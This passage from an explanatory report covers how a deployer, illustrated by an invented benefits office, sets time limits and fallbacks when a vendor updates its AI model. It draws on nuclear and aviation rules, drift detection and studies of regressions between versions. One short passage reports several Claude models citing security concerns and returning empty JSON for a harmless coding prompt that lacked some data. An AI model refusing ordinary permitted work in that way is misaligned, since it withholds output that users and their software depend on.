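| 1% to 2.5% | 6 | 10 | 950 | 10 |
| 1% to 1.75% | 3 | 20 | 3,000 | 30 |

At 100 labels a day, a rise to 1.75% would probably use up the allowance before the office could be reasonably sure the rise had occurred. The office could label 150 claims a day instead, or decide on day 20 with weaker evidence.

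Two other designs need fewer labels. If the office has kept the old scans, it can run the new model on the same claims that the old version handled. Clerks then record the right queue for each claim once and use it to score both versions, which cuts the 19 days to about 10. The office can also start with the claims where it expects the damage. If 80% of the extra errors fall in the 100 highest-stakes claims, the error rate there rises from 1% to 5.8%. By the same formula, detecting that rise takes fewer than 200 labels, though a few more would be wise because the approximation is rough at such small counts. It would be a mistake to give those claims to staff and then test the model only on the other 300, because detecting the rise there, from 1% to 1.4%, takes about 9,200 labels.

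All these numbers are calculated as if each test claim were an independent draw. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a paper on safety-critical software, examines whether this assumption makes reliability claims too optimistic. The concern applies to the benefits office because its claims arrive in groups. Ten letters from one clinic on the same template, for example, provide less evidence than ten unrelated letters. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the usual correction raises the number of labels needed from 950 to about 1,800.

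### Which limit comes first

The maximum interval ends at the risk limit, any legal deadline, or the day the vendor retires the old version, whichever comes first. The retirement date matters even to a deployer that has already switched, because after that date it cannot return to the old version if the new one fails its test.

Any of the three can come first. For comparison, we keep the same volumes, the switch on 6 October and GPT-5's retirement on 11 December, and assume that California's 45-day rule applies, as it might to a lender with the same figures.

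| What the deployer does | Risk limit | Legal deadline | Retirement | Binding date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and continues unchanged | 19 October | 20 November | 11 December | 19 October |
| Switches, with staff taking the 100 highest-stakes cases | 14 December | 20 November | 11 December | 20 November |
| Stays on GPT-5 | None | None until it switches | 11 December | 11 December |

For a public office with no statutory deadline, the binding date in the second row would be 11 December, three days before its own risk limit.

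### When updates overlap

These dates assume that the vendor does not change the model while the deployer tests it. Suppose instead that a new version arrives every 15 working days and each reassessment takes 19. The office finishes testing the first version four days after the second has replaced it. It then tests the second and finishes on day 38, when the third has been live for eight days. Each version is replaced before its reassessment is finished, so the office never runs an assessed version. If it shortens each reassessment to 10 days, it runs an assessed version for 5 days in every 15.

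The count should run from the first update the office has not assessed, and errors should carry over from one update to the next. If each update restarted the count, an office with a 10-day limit and an update every 8 days would never reach its deadline, even though it might be adding 6 harmful errors every day. By day 8, it may have accumulated 48 of the 60 errors it allows. The remaining 12 would last two more days if the system could make at most 6 errors a day after the second update, or one day if that update could add another 6 a day to those from the first.

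When a second update arrives during testing, it usually makes sense to stop testing the first and compare the newest version with the last one the office assessed. The office can reuse the clerks' work if they recorded the right queue for each claim, and not just whether one model's answer was acceptable. The right queue for a letter about an eviction doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the office can grade the next version on the same claims within hours.

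Even if every reassessment finishes on time, an allowance for each update does not limit the total number of errors in a year. Six bad updates at 60 errors each would add 360 errors to the office's usual 1,000. A deployer that receives frequent updates also needs a yearly allowance.

### How nuclear plants turn a risk cap into days

Nuclear regulation has long used limits like these. If a backup pump breaks at a US nuclear plant, the plant's licence allows it to keep running for a set time, called the completion time, while the pump is restored. *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide known as RG 1.177, describes how a plant can justify a longer completion time. The plant estimates the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, subtracts the ordinary frequency, and multiplies the difference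 by the length of the outage to get the added probability of core damage. Under the guide, the added probability for a permanent change is small if it is below one in a million for core damage and one in ten million for a large early release of radioactivity.

This is the office's formula rearranged. If losing the pump raises the frequency of core damage by 3.65 in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), the added risk is one in ten million a day, and the plant reaches the cap after 10 days. The NRC issued a second revision of the guide in January 2021. Its notice, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), describes new terminology, changes to the treatment of backup safeguards, and a clearer distinction between temporary and permanent extensions, but mentions no change to the caps.

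For a one-time extension, NRC accepts ten times as much added risk if the plant takes effective compensatory measures. The benefits office in the example is stricter, because its allowance stays at 60 even when staff take over the riskiest claims and the daily harm falls. That seems the better approach for a deployer, since the precautions don't help a claimant whose letter still goes astray. The guide also warns plants against relying too heavily on such measures, and the same warning applies to an office whose 50 days depend on tired clerks sorting 100 extra claims.

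The NRC tells plants not to submit requests that rest only on the risk calculation. It prefers customary intervals such as 24 hours, 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days, which are simpler to schedule and audit. A deployer can easily do the same, for example by writing 10 days in its policy when the formula gives 13.

Some nuclear plants recalculate how long equipment may stay out of service while it is still out. NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving such programmes, sets out the conditions. The limit never exceeds 30 days, however small the calculated risk. Staff must calculate the new limit before they make a planned change at the plant. After an unplanned change, they have at most 12 hours to do so. If the equipment has already been out for longer than the new limit, the plant begins the steps towards shutdown.

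This works well for testing a model, because the office gets new results every day. Suppose that after 5 days the clerks have labelled 500 claims and found 5 harmful errors. A rate above about 2.1% is now unlikely (at 95% confidence), so the worst case falls from 6 extra errors a day to 4.4, and the limit rises from 10 days to 13. Suppose instead that they find 12 errors in the first 300 claims. The rate could now be as high as 6.5%, or about 22 extra errors a day, which cuts the limit to less than three days. Three days have already passed, so the office should stop sending claims to the model that day, even though the original limit had a week left.

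The office could borrow two other conditions from the template. First, a plant may not use a calculated time once a system can no longer perform its safety function at all, for instance because both of its pumps have failed. The equivalent for the office would be an update that arrives when no clerk is checking anything. Second, a plant that does not yet know why one pump failed must allow for the possibility that the other has the same fault. An office that uses a second model to check the first should find out whether both come from the same vendor, since one update could weaken both on the same day.

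### How airlines use fixed categories

Aviation does without a calculation at the moment of failure. An airline may fly with certain equipment broken if the item is on its minimum equipment list, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) sorts the items into four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension by the airline itself |
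|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 calendar days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 calendar days | None |

The day the fault is recorded does not count. If a crew reports a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January to repair it. An airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if it sees abuse.

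A board of specialists draws up a master list for each type of aircraft, and an airline's own list can be stricter but not looser. To add an item, the applicant has to explain, among other things, what happens on a flight without it, how much work its absence adds for the crew, and what the next most critical failure would be. Many permissions come with conditions. For example, an aircraft may not need its landing light if it will not fly at night.

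The most useful feature for a deployer is the default that any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work before the aircraft takes off. The same default for AI would mean that a use with no written limit may not run on an unassessed model. Someone would then have to justify each delay in advance, and a forgotten use would not get unlimited time by accident. The single extension is also worth copying because it allows for a tester being sick without letting the deadline be postponed repeatedly.

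The numbers don't transfer to AI systems. A 120-day limit has the same weakness as Colorado's 90 days, because a vendor can redirect a model alias twice before the limit expires. The FAA also expects airlines to consider how several broken items affect one another. A deployer whose search tool, filter and model all changed in the same month should likewise consider how those changes interact, instead of giving each a separate 10 days.

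### Working without known failure rates

Both industries know far more about their equipment than a deployer knows about an updated model. An airline that defers a repair knows which item has failed and can often switch it off. While the benefits office delays reassessment, it doesn't know whether the updated model has a fault, and the model still answers every request.

RG 1.177 gives fairly explicit reasons for trusting its calculations. A longer outage exposes the plant to more of the same kind of risk and is unlikely to create a new way of failing, so errors in the estimates affect the "before" and "after" figures alike. The failure rates come from operating experience. NRC contrasts this with changes to a plant's design or significant changes to its operating procedures, where uncertainty matters more. A model update looks much more like a change of design. The new version may misread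 letters that the old one never got wrong, and the old error rate of 1% gives little indication of how often this will happen.

The 2.5% is therefore the least reliable number in the example. The office could base it on the worst result from testing earlier updates on its own claims, but a short record is a poor guide. If updates vary at random and the office has tested four, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next will be worse than all four. After nineteen updates the chance falls to 1 in 20, but by then the vendor may well have changed how it builds its models. An office that uses its worst past result should add a margin, which should be generous while the record is short.

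A deployer with no record has no defensible figure to divide by, so it would do better to keep the updated model away from live claims until it has the first 330 labels. These take about four days' work and would probably reveal a jump to 4%. The deployer can then use the errors its own clerks have counted to set a limit for the rest of the testing.

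## How to choose between continuing, restricting and suspending

Once the benefits office knows how long it may wait, it has to decide how to handle claims that arrive in the meantime. It doesn't yet know whether the update made the model worse, so it has to weigh the harm a worse model might do against the drawbacks of restricting or suspending its use. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's playbook on AI risk, recommends this kind of comparison, including with alternatives that don't use AI.

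If the vendor still serves the old version, the office can keep using it. The calculation below is for an office that no longer has that option and can replace the model only with staff.

### The cost of a day's wait

For each option, the office adds the cost of the fallback to the harm it expects from the model:

cost per day = extra staff cost + (chance the update is worse × extra harmful errors a day if it is × cost per error)

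Suppose that each extra harmful error costs $2,000, most of which falls on the claimant, and that a claim costs $12 more when staff handle it. The office estimates a 20% chance that the update is worse. As before, a worse update means 6 extra harmful errors a day, 4.8 of them in the 100 highest-stakes claims. All these figures are invented.

| Option | Extra staff cost | Expected harm | Total per day |
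|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | 20% × 6 × $2,000 = $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Restrict, with staff taking the 100 highest-stakes claims | 100 × $12 = $1,200 | 20% × 1.2 × $2,000 = $480 | $1,680 |
| Suspend | 400 × $12 = $4,800 | $0 | $4,800 |

Restricting use is the best option because most of the harm comes from a quarter of the claims. If the model handles one of these highest-stakes claims, the expected harm is $19.20, so it is worth paying a clerk $12 to handle it instead. For the other 300 claims, the expected harm is only $1.60 each.

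If the extra errors fell evenly across all claims, each claim would carry an expected harm of $6 at these odds, so it would not make sense to pay $12 to avoid it. Restriction would cost $3,000 a day, between the other two options. It would fall between them whatever the odds, because giving staff a random quarter of the claims amounts to suspending use for that quarter and continuing it for the rest.

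Restricting use therefore depends on identifying the risky claims without the updated model. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, describes a similar problem in US food benefits, where states lack the staff to double-check every case and many use statistical models to find the riskiest ones. The benefits office could pick out risky claims by form type or with a similar model. But these methods rely on past errors, and an updated model may fail on claims that never used to cause trouble, so clerks should also check a random sample of the remaining claims.

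The office's estimate of 20% is shaky. If one of its last five updates was worse, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Fortunately, the office only needs to know which side of a break-even point it is on:

- Restriction beats continuing when the chance of a worse update is above 12.5%, because $12 is 12.5% of the $96 of harm that a worse update would add per highest-stakes claim.
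- Suspension beats continuing above 40%, because $12 is 40% of the $30 it would add per claim on average.
- Suspension never beats restriction in this example. Even if the update were certainly worse, restriction would cost $3,600 a day.

The estimate of $2,000 per error is just as uncertain, but the decision is not very sensitive to it. If there is a 20% chance that the update is worse, restriction is the cheapest option for any cost per error between $1,250 and $15,000.

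### When the cheapest option is unacceptable

The law can dictate the choice, as it does for deployers of high-risk systems in the EU who have reason to think that use presents a risk. Otherwise, the main weakness of the calculation is that it uses averages. An average of $2,000 can include twenty claimants who are paid a week late and one who loses a home to an eviction the office can't undo. The office should give staff any claim in which a mistake would be permanent, even if the model has the lower average cost, unless staff are likely to make the same mistake.

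The office should also be wary of harm that its monitoring can't detect. If nobody rereads the claims in the ordinary queue, the office won't find out that an urgent letter was misfiled there, and the claimant may not know either. The office would then have no reason to change course, and the harm could continue for as long as it used the model. NIST suggests collecting feedback from affected groups about effects that are not otherwise visible. That helps, but people in a crisis are among the least likely to fill in a feedback form.

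The choice also depends on who bears the risk. If the office puts the chance of a worse update at 10%, continuing is cheapest, at $1,200 a day against $1,440 for restriction. But claimants bear most of the cost of continuing, while under restriction they bear only $240 a day and the office pays the other $1,200 in staff time. Unlike employees who volunteer to try an updated memo assistant, claimants haven't agreed to accept the system's faults, and they usually can't take their claim elsewhere. The office therefore has a good reason to choose restriction despite the extra $240 a day.

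### When stopping harms the people who use the service

One objection to suspension is that claimants need the service to keep running. The $4,800 in the table holds only if the office has enough clerks. Chohlas-Wood cites one state's finding that a fairly broad check of a food-benefit case took about 7.5 minutes. At that rate, checking 400 claims a day would take 50 hours and require more than six full-time clerks, while checking only the 100 highest-stakes claims would take 12.5 hours.

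If the clerks can sort only 250 of the 400 claims that arrive each day, 150 are left unread. About 15 of those will be urgent, since 40 in every 400 claims are. Suspension would then delay more urgent claims than the worst credible update would misplace. The backlog would also keep growing, reaching 1,500 claims after ten working days.

Moving staff from other work can also harm people. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), US agencies deny food benefits to many eligible people because of missed interviews or application errors. An office that takes clerks off the phones to sort letters could easily cause more such denials.

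The clerks may also make more errors than the model. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations on 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California. Those who worked alone answered 49% correctly. Even suggestions from a poor chatbot, which was right 53% to 73% of the time, raised this to 57%, and suggestions from a nearly perfect one raised it to 76%. The researchers chose difficult questions and told participants not to look anything up, so caseworkers probably do better in their ordinary work.

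In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant made 62% fewer errors than unassisted reviewers when checking the balance owed, and 48% fewer when checking the debtor's address. A court that suspended such a tool would probably see more errors.

Small differences in clerks' accuracy can reverse the decision in the claims example. The table assumes that clerks make harmful errors in 1% of the highest-stakes claims, as the old version did. If their true rate is 1.5%, they add half an error a day, and restriction costs $2,680, which is more than continuing costs. The break-even rate is about 1.36%. Distinguishing that rate from 1% would take about 11,000 labelled claims for each group, too many to collect during an update. The office can build up a record of its clerks' accuracy beforehand, since that accuracy doesn't depend on the vendor's release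 schedule.

### How many errors human review catches

A form of restriction that may cost less is to let the model sort every claim and have a clerk check its answers on the 100 highest-stakes ones. Suppose a check costs $6, half as much as sorting a claim by hand. If clerks catch 90% of the extra errors in those 100 claims, this option costs $1,272 a day, less than any option in the table. If they catch 44%, it costs $2,155 a day, and having clerks sort those claims by hand would cost less. The two options cost the same at a catch rate of about 69%.

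The 44% was measured on a different task. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which is discouraging for an office mainly worried about urgent claims that the model fails to mark. They also disputed 10% of the correct ratings. Clerks might do better, because sorting a claim is less subjective than judging a lesson, but the office shouldn't assume they will catch 90% of errors without testing them on planted errors of its own.

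Reviewers seem to do particularly badly when they see a wrong answer before forming their own view. In the caseworker experiment, wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions from 75% to about 30%. Participants said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and their opinion of its accuracy was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Staff may therefore not notice if an update makes the model worse. This tendency to over-rely on automated output, called automation bias, appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

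A Michigan benefits case also gives reason for caution, although its software was not a modern language model. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the findings that a computer program had made alone, and 44% of those where the program had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but they evidently missed thousands of unsound findings.

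The better design is for clerks to sort the highest-stakes claims without seeing the model's answer. The office runs the updated model on the same claims and compares the results afterwards. Clerks can't defer to an answer they haven't seen, and any disagreement gets a second look, even when the clerk made the mistake. The office also gets 100 comparisons a day for its reassessment, from the claims where a bad update would do the most damage. This costs the full $12 per claim, but the same money covers much of the testing.

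### Criteria for a deployer without reliable figures

Many deployers can't put a price on an error or a probability on a bad update. They can still look at the things that drive those numbers:

| Criterion | Favours continuing | Favours restricting | Favours suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Errors are minor and staff can correct them | Serious errors fall in cases that staff can pick out | Any case could end in permanent harm |
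| Size of the disclosed change | A fix to one documented fault | A new version of the same model | A different model, with little information about it |
| Access to new tools | No new tools | New tools that the deployer can switch off | New tools that act on live cases and that it can't switch off |
| Quality of monitoring | Staff check a random sample of all outputs every day | Staff check only some kinds of output | Nobody would notice errors in time to act |
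| Quality of the fallback | Staff are scarce or make more errors | Good staff are available for the riskiest cases | Staff or another tested model can do all the work |
| Who loses if the system stops | People who need an answer soon | People whose cases staff can put first | Only employees, who lose some convenience |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, since one of them can outweigh the rest. Excellent monitoring, for example, doesn't justify letting the model close files when that ability hasn't been tested. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises NIST's suggested actions, which include bypassing or deactivating individual components of a system. The deployer could therefore turn off file closing and let the model continue sorting.

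The size of the announced change deserves the least weight. A large change is a good reason for caution, but a small one, such as OpenAI's September fix to image understanding, is only weak evidence that the deployer's results will stay the same.

### Detecting a worse model while it is in use

An office that continues or restricts use needs to find out quickly if it chose wrongly. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for such problems, the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The benefits office could apply it to the 100 random claims its clerks label each day. Each harmful error adds 60 points and each correct result subtracts 1, but the score never falls below zero. The weights reflect how much more or less likely each result is at an error rate of 2.5% than at the old rate of 1%. If the error rate rises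 to 2.5%, the score climbs instead of repeatedly drifting back to zero as it does at the old rate.

The threshold determines how often the office gets a false alarm and how long it takes to notice a real change. These are approximate averages for the example:

| Alarm when the score passes | Working days between false alarms | Working days to detect a rise to 2.5% | Extra harmful errors by then |
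|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 180 | 30 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 240 | 85 | 3.9 | 23 |
| 300 | 230 | 5.1 | 31 |

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off in a stream of numbers whose average shifts slightly at the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it would raise a false alarm at observation 112.

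The right threshold depends on what the office does after an alarm. If the alarm is false, three days of restriction cost $3,600 in staff time, and three days of suspension cost $14,400. It therefore makes sense to restrict at a fairly low score and to demand stronger evidence before suspending.

Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's test minimises the worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts. The proof assumes independent observations and known patterns before and after the change, which the paper calls extremely oversimplified in practice. The office's figure of 2.5% for the error rate after the change is only a guess. If the true rate is 1.75%, a threshold of 240 takes about 10 days to produce an alarm, and about 30 extra errors occur in that time.

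Some warning signs don't require labels. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the share of breast images that a model called negative. The test detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. The benefits office could similarly track the share of claims that the model marks urgent, and would soon notice if it fell from 10% to 6%. This check would miss an update that marked the usual number of claims urgent but chose the wrong ones, so clerks would still need to label a sample.

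### Moving between the options, and who decides

The office should write down in advance what would make it change course. Otherwise staff will have to argue about the meaning of a bad result while the model is still sorting claims. NIST's profile for generative AI, which myctrl.tools reproduces, recommends setting specific criteria for deactivating a system and reviewing them regularly. The benefits office might use these:

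| Move | Condition | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to restrict | The score passes 180, the model gains an untested tool, or 8 working days pass | The supervisor on duty |
| Restrict to suspend | Staff trace a permanent harm to the model, the score passes 180 again after restarting at zero, or 18 working days pass | The supervisor on duty |
| Suspend to restrict | The first 330 labelled results show no serious rise in errors, and staff can take the highest-stakes claims | The head of service, with the lead tester's agreement |
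| Any option to normal use | The office completes its reassessment and the results are acceptable | The head of service, with the lead tester's agreement |

The time limits come from the allowance of 60 extra errors. Eight days of unchanged use could produce 48 of them. If staff then handle the highest-stakes claims themselves, the remaining 12 would last another 10 days, at 1.2 a day. An office that continued unchanged until day 10 would have used the whole allowance and would have to suspend use without first restricting it.

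Missing a deadline should automatically restrict or suspend use of the system. The office can put the dates in its software, so that on day 9 the highest-stakes claims go to clerks and on day 19 all claims do. Staff must be able to handle the claims this sends them. If they can sort only 250 a day, the office should decide beforehand which 150 the model may keep, such as changes of address, and have the head of service sign for them with an end date. The manager who missed the deadline shouldn't be the one who approves any extension.

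The table makes it easier to tighten restrictions than to loosen them. Restricting the model without good cause wastes some staff time, but making a supervisor wait for a committee may leave a faulty model running all weekend. Loosening needs a second person because the head of service has targets to meet. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns of misaligned incentives between model developers and validators. Like the 2011 guidance it replaced, it recommends that a bank using a model before validation is complete tell the people concerned and add controls, such as closer monitoring. That advice fits the benefits office well, although the guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover generative AI.

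NIST also wants organisations to make sure the people responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system understand that role, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Many organisations appear unready for this. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 3,400 professionals polled did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. The benefits office can find out how quickly it could halt its model by turning it off for an afternoon when no update is due. This would also show how many claims its clerks can sort in an hour, and how close the real cost is to $12.

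## What controlled tests of model updates show

The benefits office's 20% chance that the new version is worse is an estimate, and a controlled test replaces part of it with a measurement. The office runs the old and new versions on the same claims, with the same instructions and settings, so that only the version differs. Researchers have published many such comparisons since 2019. Newer models mostly score higher on average, but they get some cases wrong that the old version got right, and those cases are often of the same kind.

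### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, sort the results of an update into four outcomes. Both versions can be right, both can be wrong, the new version can correct an old error, or it can fail a case that the old version handled correctly. The last outcome is a regression, which researchers also call a negative flip. The benefits office might get these invented results from its 2,000 old claims:

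| Type of claim | Claims | Old version right | New version right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed forms, not urgent | 1,500 | 1,430 | 1,468 | 48 | 10 |
| Handwritten letters, not urgent | 300 | 278 | 280 | 10 | 8 |
| Urgent claims | 200 | 192 | 172 | 2 | 22 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,920 | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy on urgent claims falls from 96% to 86%, because the new version misses 28 of them where the old one missed 8. Overall accuracy still rises from 95% to 96%, so an office that checked only that figure would adopt the new version.

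The kind of error matters as well as the kind of case. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* tested software that takes notes on a hospital ward. Upgrading the model raised accuracy from 69% to 80% and cut omissions from 21.6% to 9.3%, but errors of commission, where the note contains something it shouldn't, rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. The test had only five cases, so the rise could be due to chance, but a hospital would want to investigate it before upgrading.

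A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on two pairs of small open models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but the newer versions did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions in the Llama pair and 12.7% in the Qwen pair. Chance could explain the Qwen figure, since randomly swapping the version labels produced about as many declines. For Llama, comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability.

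Repeating a test matters less for the overall score than for individual claims. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran their tests of Google's Gemini models three times with the randomness setting at zero, and the overall scores barely changed. The benefits office could therefore rely on a single run for its overall score, but should use three before deciding which individual claims the model now gets wrong because of the update.

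### Earlier findings on trust and prompts

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the earlier experiments on how people adapt to an update. Online workers played a game in which an AI assistant judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves for no gain or loss, so they did best by learning which objects the assistant got wrong.

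Halfway through the experiment, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers' scores improved if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced errors on objects the assistant used to get right, workers earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when to trust the assistant. The same could happen to clerks who have learned to double-check handwritten letters. If an updated model reads handwriting well but misfiles typed forms, the clerks will keep checking the letters instead of the forms until someone shows them the new results by claim type.

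The researchers also trained simple models to predict reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All of them improved with more data, but one retrained model for hospital deaths was right on only 40% of the cases its predecessor had got right. In the table above, the corresponding figure is 98% for all claims and 89% for urgent ones.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested how well five hosted OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family could spot abusive posts among 1,000 public comments and 174 discussions between software developers on GitHub. They tried four wordings of the prompt and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In the GitHub set, abusive discussions made up 42.5% of the items but 90% of the answers that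 became wrong.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to an update in 2026, but the method is less dated. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, because single answers change too often to treat every change as a failure, and an overall score is too coarse to show which kinds of cases got worse. They also recommend recording the prompt's version along with the model's, because more than half of the updates improved results for some prompts and worsened them for others.

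Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. The models used a four-point scale to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, a task fairly close to sorting claims into queues. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. An office whose new model fails its test should therefore try rewriting the prompt before rejecting the model. It should then test the new prompt on claims it did not use while rewriting, because the prompt may work only on the claims it was fitted to.

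Echterhoff and colleagues found regressions when they updated small open models, and trained an add-on that reduced them by up to 40%. The add-on requires access to the model's weights, which the deployer of a hosted model doesn't have. More useful to the benefits office is their argument that replacing one wrong answer with another can make a model worse for its users. Suppose the old version put every illegible letter in the change-of-address queue, and a clerk knew to look for them there. A new version that spreads those letters across six queues is worse for the office, even if it is equally accurate.

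### A trial of adoption gates

Chishti and colleagues turned these lessons into the adoption gates described earlier. In their example, the gate for a company's coding assistant might require more than 95% of the generated database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the agreed format, and a security audit to find no violations. If an update fails any of these requirements, the company changes the prompt or workflow, or activates a fallback, and then tests again.

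They tried out the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, running each prompt three to five times. The prompts covered authentication (such as password handling), checks on input data, and structured output such as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The authentication and database functions remained stable. Structured output broke more often:

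- Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items.
- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata.
- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python.
- Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cited security concerns and returned empty JSON for a prompt with missing data, where Haiku 3.5 had produced an answer.

A person might not mind some of these changes, and the refusals may even be an improvement, but any of the changes can break a program written for the old format. If the benefits office's model starts to answer "urgent (housing)" instead of "urgent", the software may be unable to file the claim. This is one of the easier faults to catch, because a program can check the format of every answer even when the correct queue is unknown.

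The trial shows that a deployer can build such tests with few resources, but it doesn't show how often updates cause failures. The researchers generated the responses manually through Claude's web interface, which doesn't offer fixed version identifiers or control over settings, and scored part of the output by inspection. They wrote the prompts around failures they expected and set the thresholds by intuition. Some of their comparisons are between models of different sizes, such as Haiku and Opus, a change that a deployer staying with one product line would not face in an ordinary update.

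Three to five runs are also too few to support a threshold of 100%. If a fault occurs in one answer out of ten, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers have a format error, the office would need about 300 answers in a row without one. It has 2,000 old claims on file, which is enough to run that test.

### Successive versions in medicine

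Tests on medical questions give the best evidence that updates usually help. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis, reports average accuracy on biomedical questions of 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 82% for GPT-4, and 90% for GPT-4o and o1. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by a similar amount in nearly every topic, but Gemini 2.5's strengths by topic bore almost no relation to those of the first Gemini. A hospital would not have known which pattern to expect before testing.

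Some later updates brought little or no measurable gain. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from China's medical licensing exam. DeepSeek scored 92.0% with R1 and 91.0% with V3.2, while ChatGPT scored 87.2% with 4o and 89.3% with 5.2. Neither change was statistically significant. Two senior clinicians judged that about 60% to 65% of each model's errors could have directly affected a patient's safety or treatment.

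The researchers compared total scores rather than individual answers, so DeepSeek's net loss of six correct answers could mean six regressions and no improvements, or sixty regressions and fifty-four improvements. The second case would be a much bigger change for a doctor who had learned where the old version was reliable.

In a small pilot, *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, ChatGPT-5 matched the reference decision more often than ChatGPT-4o for precancerous lesions of the cervix (82% against 73%), but less often for cervical cancer (43% against 71%). The cancer percentages are consistent with a sample of seven cases, in which two cases would account for the whole drop. This is a good reason to test more cancer cases, but not enough evidence to conclude that the update made the model worse at them.

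In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested models on 142 questions about Australian rules on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and similar matters. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.2%, up from 72.8% for Opus 4.8, while Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4%, down from 64.7% for Qwen 3.7 Max. The confidence intervals overlap in both pairs, so even changes of seven to ten points are uncertain with a test of this size.

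Epstein's test also shows how an answer key can go out of date. One answer came from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were scored as wrong. The benefits office could make the same mistake if the rules on urgent claims have changed since launch. A clerk should reread each apparent regression before anyone attributes it to the model. At 100 claims a day, rereading the 40 regressions in the table would take less than half a day.

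### Successive versions in hiring and investment

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented job applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference. An employer that had adjusted its hiring process to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have added to the opposite bias after switching to GPT-4o-mini.

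Newer models are not always less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five OpenAI models and found that stereotypes often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

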